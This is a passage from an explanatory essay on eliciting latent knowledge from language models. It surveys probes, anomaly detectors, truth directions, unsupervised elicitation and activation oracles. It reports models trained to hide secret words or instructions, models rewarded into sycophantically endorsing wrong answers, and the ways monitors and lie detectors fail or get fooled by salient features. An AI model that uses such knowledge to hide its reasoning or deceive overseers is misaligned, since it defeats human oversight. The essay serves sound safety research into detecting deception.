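The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that when the maps needn't be linear, *any* network can be matched perfectly to *any* algorithm that gives the same outputs, under fairly weak assumptions. One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different values in the network's layers. In an experiment, they matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for working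 out which of two people a sentence refers to, and reached 100% accuracy.

In the vault, "answer according to *d*" and "answer according to *v*" give the same outputs in every training case. If a reporter meets the theorem's assumptions, an engineer with unrestricted maps could find either algorithm in it, whichever one it had learned, so a perfect score on the interventions would not show that the reporter was honest.

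Restricting the maps avoids this result, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some facts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Fodor has similar difficulty saying which possible worlds are closest. One result that does support preferring simple maps is that the map needed for perfect accuracy becomes less complex as a language model trains. This suggests that simple maps pick up something the model has learned.

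### Causal theories and language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein use interventions to argue that language models represent the world. They take from Fodor the requirement that a representation help cause what a system does. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program, called a probe, could identify from the model's internal values which squares were black, white or empty.

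The probe's success might not show that the model represented the board. The model might store only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from the moves. The researchers therefore altered the values that seemed to represent a square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using those values. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a similar check for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should predict "apples", and if someone changes its internal record of "these" from plural to singular, it should predict "apple".

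Causal theories also require the right connection to the world, and a model that reads only text has never encountered a cat. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes the model's internal values, so a causal chain connects the two, though it is long. They describe Fodor's asymmetric dependence in a footnote, with the example of a mule painted to look like a zebra, but they don't apply the test to a model.

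If we do apply asymmetric dependence here, the model's internal values could be about cats or about text about cats, just as the picture was a rival to the diamond. If cats stopped causing people to write about them, such text would still produce the same internal values, so breaking the link this way implies that the values are about the text. We can't settle the question by altering the values, as the researchers did with Othello-GPT, because cats and text about cats both come earlier in the causal chain than the alteration.

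## What have experiments on language models shown?

Researchers can test a method for eliciting knowledge without knowing what each of a model's internal values represents. They choose questions on which the truth differs from what a particular speaker would say, and check whether the method's output matches the truth or the speaker's answer. The speaker might be an unreliable character, a user who wants agreement or a human marker who makes mistakes. Many of these experiments use a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The language model then corresponds to the vault's predictor, and the probe to the reporter.

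### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so they would reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78. Training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 "quirky" models.

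In the main experiments, the probes learned only from Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. Mallen and colleagues point out that such a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, and the two differ on Bob's questions.

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On the hardest quarter of the questions, probes that had learned Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and probes that had learned the correct answers from Alice's questions averaged 0.87. The best method learned from Alice's easy questions and recovered 75% of the gap between these averages on Bob's hard questions, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79. When the training and test questions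 did not differ in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

The probes mostly followed the truth rather than what Bob would say, most reliably in the network's middle layers and less predictably in the later ones. But the models still had to answer Alice's questions correctly, which could explain why they kept track of the correct answer. Bob's rules are also crude, so a probe that doesn't match his answers might still match those of a more careful person, even where that person is wrong.

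### Detecting Bob without knowing his name

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model produced an answer in its usual way. Their detector learned the model's typical activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged activations that differed too much from them. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

However, every normal example contained the word "Alice", so the detector could succeed just by flagging examples without it. In 2025, Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names not used in training. On every task but one, the extra names made detection worse or no better.

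The results also depended heavily on the model. With access to a batch of unlabelled test cases, the best detector scored 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. An owner who wants to catch the first theft can't wait to collect a batch. The best detector without one scored 0.87 in the Mistral experiments, according to an interim report by EleutherAI, a research group involved in both studies.

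Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.964 where Alice and Bob disagreed and 0.926 where they agreed, so it flagged Bob's way of answering almost as well when the answer was true. An anomaly detector should do this, but it means that an alarm doesn't show that the answer is false.

### Probes that find somebody's opinion

The probes that did best on the quirky models learned from correct answers. An older hope was to find a model's knowledge without any answers, by using the fact that beliefs should be consistent. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, gives a probe pairs of texts that answer the same question in opposite ways. Let p⁺ be the probability the probe assigns to "yes" being correct and p⁻ the probability it assigns to "no" being correct. Training minimises

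[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so the probe can't minimize the loss by assigning 0.5 to both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions perfectly. Let h be 1 if Alice thinks the answer is "yes" and 0 if she thinks it is "no". A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]² = 0 and the second min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. A probe that tracks the truth would also score zero, so the method gives no reason to prefer it to one that tracks Alice's opinions.

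The proof shows only that such a probe could exist, so Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews to test whether training would find one. They told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, and added at random that she thought a review was positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. When each prompt instead ended with a meaningless word, "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the word perfectly.

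Experiments with the quirky models found a similar weakness. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it was trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when its training data also included Bob's questions.

Correct labels don't remove the problem completely, because language models encode some surprising features. In Llama 2 13B, a simple probe can detect whether a sentence has exactly one of two unrelated properties, such as beginning with "Alice" and containing "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination. Similar probes worked almost perfectly for other arbitrary pairs. When the model's weights were shuffled, the probe for "Alice" and "not" did no better than a simple guess based on the two properties separately.

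This matters in the vault because a reporter that answered "yes" when exactly one of D (diamond) and T (tampering) was true would pass training but get every tampered case wrong. This is the toy model's fourth possible reporter, which might have seemed too contrived to occur. A probe that gave equal weight to D and to "exactly one of D and T" would drop to chance whenever there was tampering, because the two would then always have opposite truth values.

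In practice, probes often do better than this. A probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" worked well on statements beginning with "Bob", though probes trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements containing it. Perhaps models encode simple features more strongly than combinations of them, but nobody has fully explained why they would.

### What does a truth direction track?

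A probe of this kind finds a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use such directions in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave models a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", followed by a conclusion, such as that New York's days are shortest in December. They moved the premise's activations along the truth direction and measured whether the conclusion's activations moved along it too.

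The results, from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, suggest that the directions help produce the model's conclusions and don't just record them. But Schouten and colleagues also found that premises, including unrelated sentences and strings of random characters, often changed a probe's verdict when they shouldn't have.

They distinguish a belief the model has regardless of the text from one it would have if the text were true. The second is close to what a trusting reader would believe. A probe for the second kind might therefore behave like the human simulator when the text is misleading, even though the direction it finds plays a part in the model's reasoning.

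The direction a probe finds also depends on what researchers count as true. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 16 models, then retrained them after changing some of the labels. Labelling meaningless statements as true, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", flipped up to 40% of a probe's judgements. Doing the same with statements from well-known fiction, such as one about the location of Bikini Bottom, flipped at most 8.2%. The models' activations stayed the same, so these figures measure changes in the probes, not in the models' beliefs. The vault's owner has the same problem, because the training cases don't settle how a probe should classify unfamiliar ones.

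More recent work gives some reason to think that models store truth and human opinion separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people in some past era believed with falsehoods they didn't. The direction of a probe that distinguishes the two is nearly at right angles to the truth probe's. If models generally kept what is true apart from what people believe, training could in principle find either. But the paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief.

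*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a probe trained only on honest contexts, where the true answer is also the one the model should give. When the model has to deceive, the probe still finds the true answer in the middle layers but gives the opposite answer in later ones. A score below chance does not show that the model has lost the truth, since reversing the probe's answers would give a good score. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends fitting probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception exist, but the vault's owner has none for tampering that nobody can detect.

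### Training on what people can check

Some newer methods try to get truthful answers on questions that people find hard. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested one that searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from each other. One task was to pick which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. People's answers often differed from the truth on this task, with human annotators right only 60% of the time. The method was right 80% of the time, the same as training on correct labels.

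However, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also includes a task designed to defeat its method, in which a poem counts as better than another if it mentions the sun. The model had no reason to associate the sun with quality, and the method did no better than guessing. The method can find a concept that already stands out to the model, but it has no way to detect that the user wants a different one.

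*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested what happens when something stands out more than the truth. The tests included "easy-to-hard" methods, which resemble the plan for the vault. One such method trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to school maths problems.

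Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so an irrelevant difference between the solutions was not enough by itself to cause the larger drop. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a character's agreement matters more because it stands out more to the model.

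The methods had similar trouble with comments by politicians. With a prompt about whether a comment was factually correct, the output of every method except one kind of ensemble matched the comment's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. An ensemble combines the outputs of many probes, in the hope that some of them detect the right feature. Using ensembles or combining supervised with unsupervised training sometimes helped, but not reliably.

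Another test comes closer to the vault's missing cases. The methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, given training sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. Only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Training on easy facts can therefore carry over to a very different question, but success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another.

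### Telling the model who is marking

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) takes a different approach. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. The hope is that the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and can work out what the better one would want.

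One experiment used one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and the model has to judge whether it is correct. The evaluator has a suggestibility score *s*, which sets the reward for agreeing with the user:

| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| wrong | *s* | 1 |

With *s* = 1.2, a model earns more by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting it. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt told the model how suggestible its evaluator was. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with 0% suggestibility.

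Models trained with descriptions endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average (the false-positive rate), compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. When the descriptions didn't match the actual rewards, the rate was 47.6%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But in three of the nine training runs, the model kept its original tendency to agree. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so developers couldn't have predicted from the method which kind of model they would get.

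With this method, the model still simulates an evaluator, but one whose verdicts match the truth. The addition experiment was also easier than the vault, where no training case rewards the honest reporter over the human simulator. In the addition experiment, some training cases did reward honesty over agreement, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than endorsing it whenever *s* was below 1.

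In another experiment, all the training answers were politically slanted. The prompts labelled them as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative, and the test used the new label "unbiased". The model scored 49.8% for even-handedness after training without labels and 64.8% after training with them. It had scored 82.0% before any training on slanted answers, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. The scores came from an AI model in the same family as the one that wrote the training answers. There is also no single true answer for an even-handed article to report.

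The vault's owner could apply this by describing the training judge as someone who sees only the screen, and later describing a judge who sees the whole room. But no training case would show what the second judge would say about a forged picture. The reporter would have to infer this from the description and the information inside the predictor, and neither experiment tested whether it would.

### Reporters that answer in words

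A probe gives a single score, whereas the Alignment Research Center wanted a reporter that answers questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something closer to such a reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read.

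Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the ones whose activations it received. The researchers then tested it on models with secrets, which it had never seen in training.

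One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The word was not in the text either, so an oracle that only reconstructed the text would not find it. The activation oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that examined the model's internals managed 4%. In another test, models followed a hidden instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. In both tests the models had learned something they would not say, and the oracle reported it more often than the earlier methods did.

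A language model that reads activations can also give correct answers without learning anything from them that isn't in the original text. Three months earlier, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, had shown this with older systems of the same kind. They asked about simple facts, such as a country's currency. A reader with access to Llama 3's activations was right 64% of the time on average, the same as Llama 3 when given only the text and the question.

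Li and colleagues then created cases in which the reader and the model under study knew different things. They taught the model facts about imaginary people, and asked the reader where those people came from:

| What the model under study had learned | Reader's accuracy on country of origin |
|---|---|
| Details that fit the person's name | 72% |
| The same kinds of details, shuffled between people | 3% |
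| Invented people and invented details | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could guess the answer from the name. When it was given activations from the model with shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

In the reverse test, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the reader but not to the model under study. A reader that reported only what was in the model should have given none of the invented answers, but this one gave them between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. It used what it had been taught and attributed the result to the other model, so it was neither an honest reporter nor a human simulator. In the vault, such a reporter would pass every training case that it could solve for itself.

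Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Average accuracy across the openly available models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles seem to find some information that exists only in the other model. They also often guess wrong, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

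Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to correct this with better training questions in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026). They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part and asked about the second. They chose questions that the text of the first part didn't answer but its activations might. Together with other changes, this raised a combined test score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.435.

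Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked it ten times and kept only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on, it was right 94.3% of the time, but this left answers for only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement is good evidence that an answer isn't a random guess, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't come from a human simulator, which could give the same false answer every time.

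Another of their results shows that the reporter problem also arises in the oracle itself. The original oracle had information about another model that its answers did not convey. When asked whether that model was being sycophantic, it was right only half the time, which is no better than chance, and it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83.

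### When the experimenters know the answer

These experiments can show that a method's output depends on something other than the truth. In the film-review experiment, the researchers assigned Alice's opinions at random, so the probes' outputs could not have matched her opinions by a coincidence of which reviews she liked. But they trained new probes for each version of the data, so the result shows which feature training finds, not what a finished probe would do if a causal link broke. The tests on Bob's questions come closer to testing that, because they apply a finished probe where the usual match between the model's answer and the truth no longer holds.

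Dependence on the truth itself is harder to show. Researchers can add Alice's opinion without changing the review, but they can't make 23 + 45 = 68 false without changing the sum, so a probe that separates true sums from false ones might be responding to some other difference between the texts. The difficulty is greater for facts about the world, because a model learns about them only from its training texts. If a country changed its currency tomorrow, an already trained model's activations for an old sentence about the currency would stay the same.

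In nearly every experiment, the researchers knew the truth, or at least had labels they trusted, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed researcher would say would have scored as well as one that tracked the truth. Bob's mistakes rule out a probe that simulates Bob, and the blog posts rule out one that simulates the annotators, but neither rules out one that simulates a well-informed researcher.

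Some experiments also exclude the cases where the model's belief differs from the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether probes can recover what a model normally believes while it plays a character who says otherwise. To find the normal belief, the researchers sample five answers from the model as an ordinary assistant, and discard the question if those answers disagree with the known truth. This ensures that the model knows the answers it contradicts, but it also removes the model's honest mistakes, so the remaining questions can't show whether a probe tracks the model's belief or the facts.

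In one test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no answer key. They hoped that the methods would be confident only about the maths. The maths would have accounted for half of the overall variation in scores if the scores for both kinds of statement had varied equally. Its share was below 60% for every method that used no labels on the hard questions, so these methods were nearly as confident about the politics. The researchers could recognise this failure because they knew which statements were political. They warn that when people use such methods to find wrongdoing that no human would notice, a failure may stay hidden until it does serious damage.
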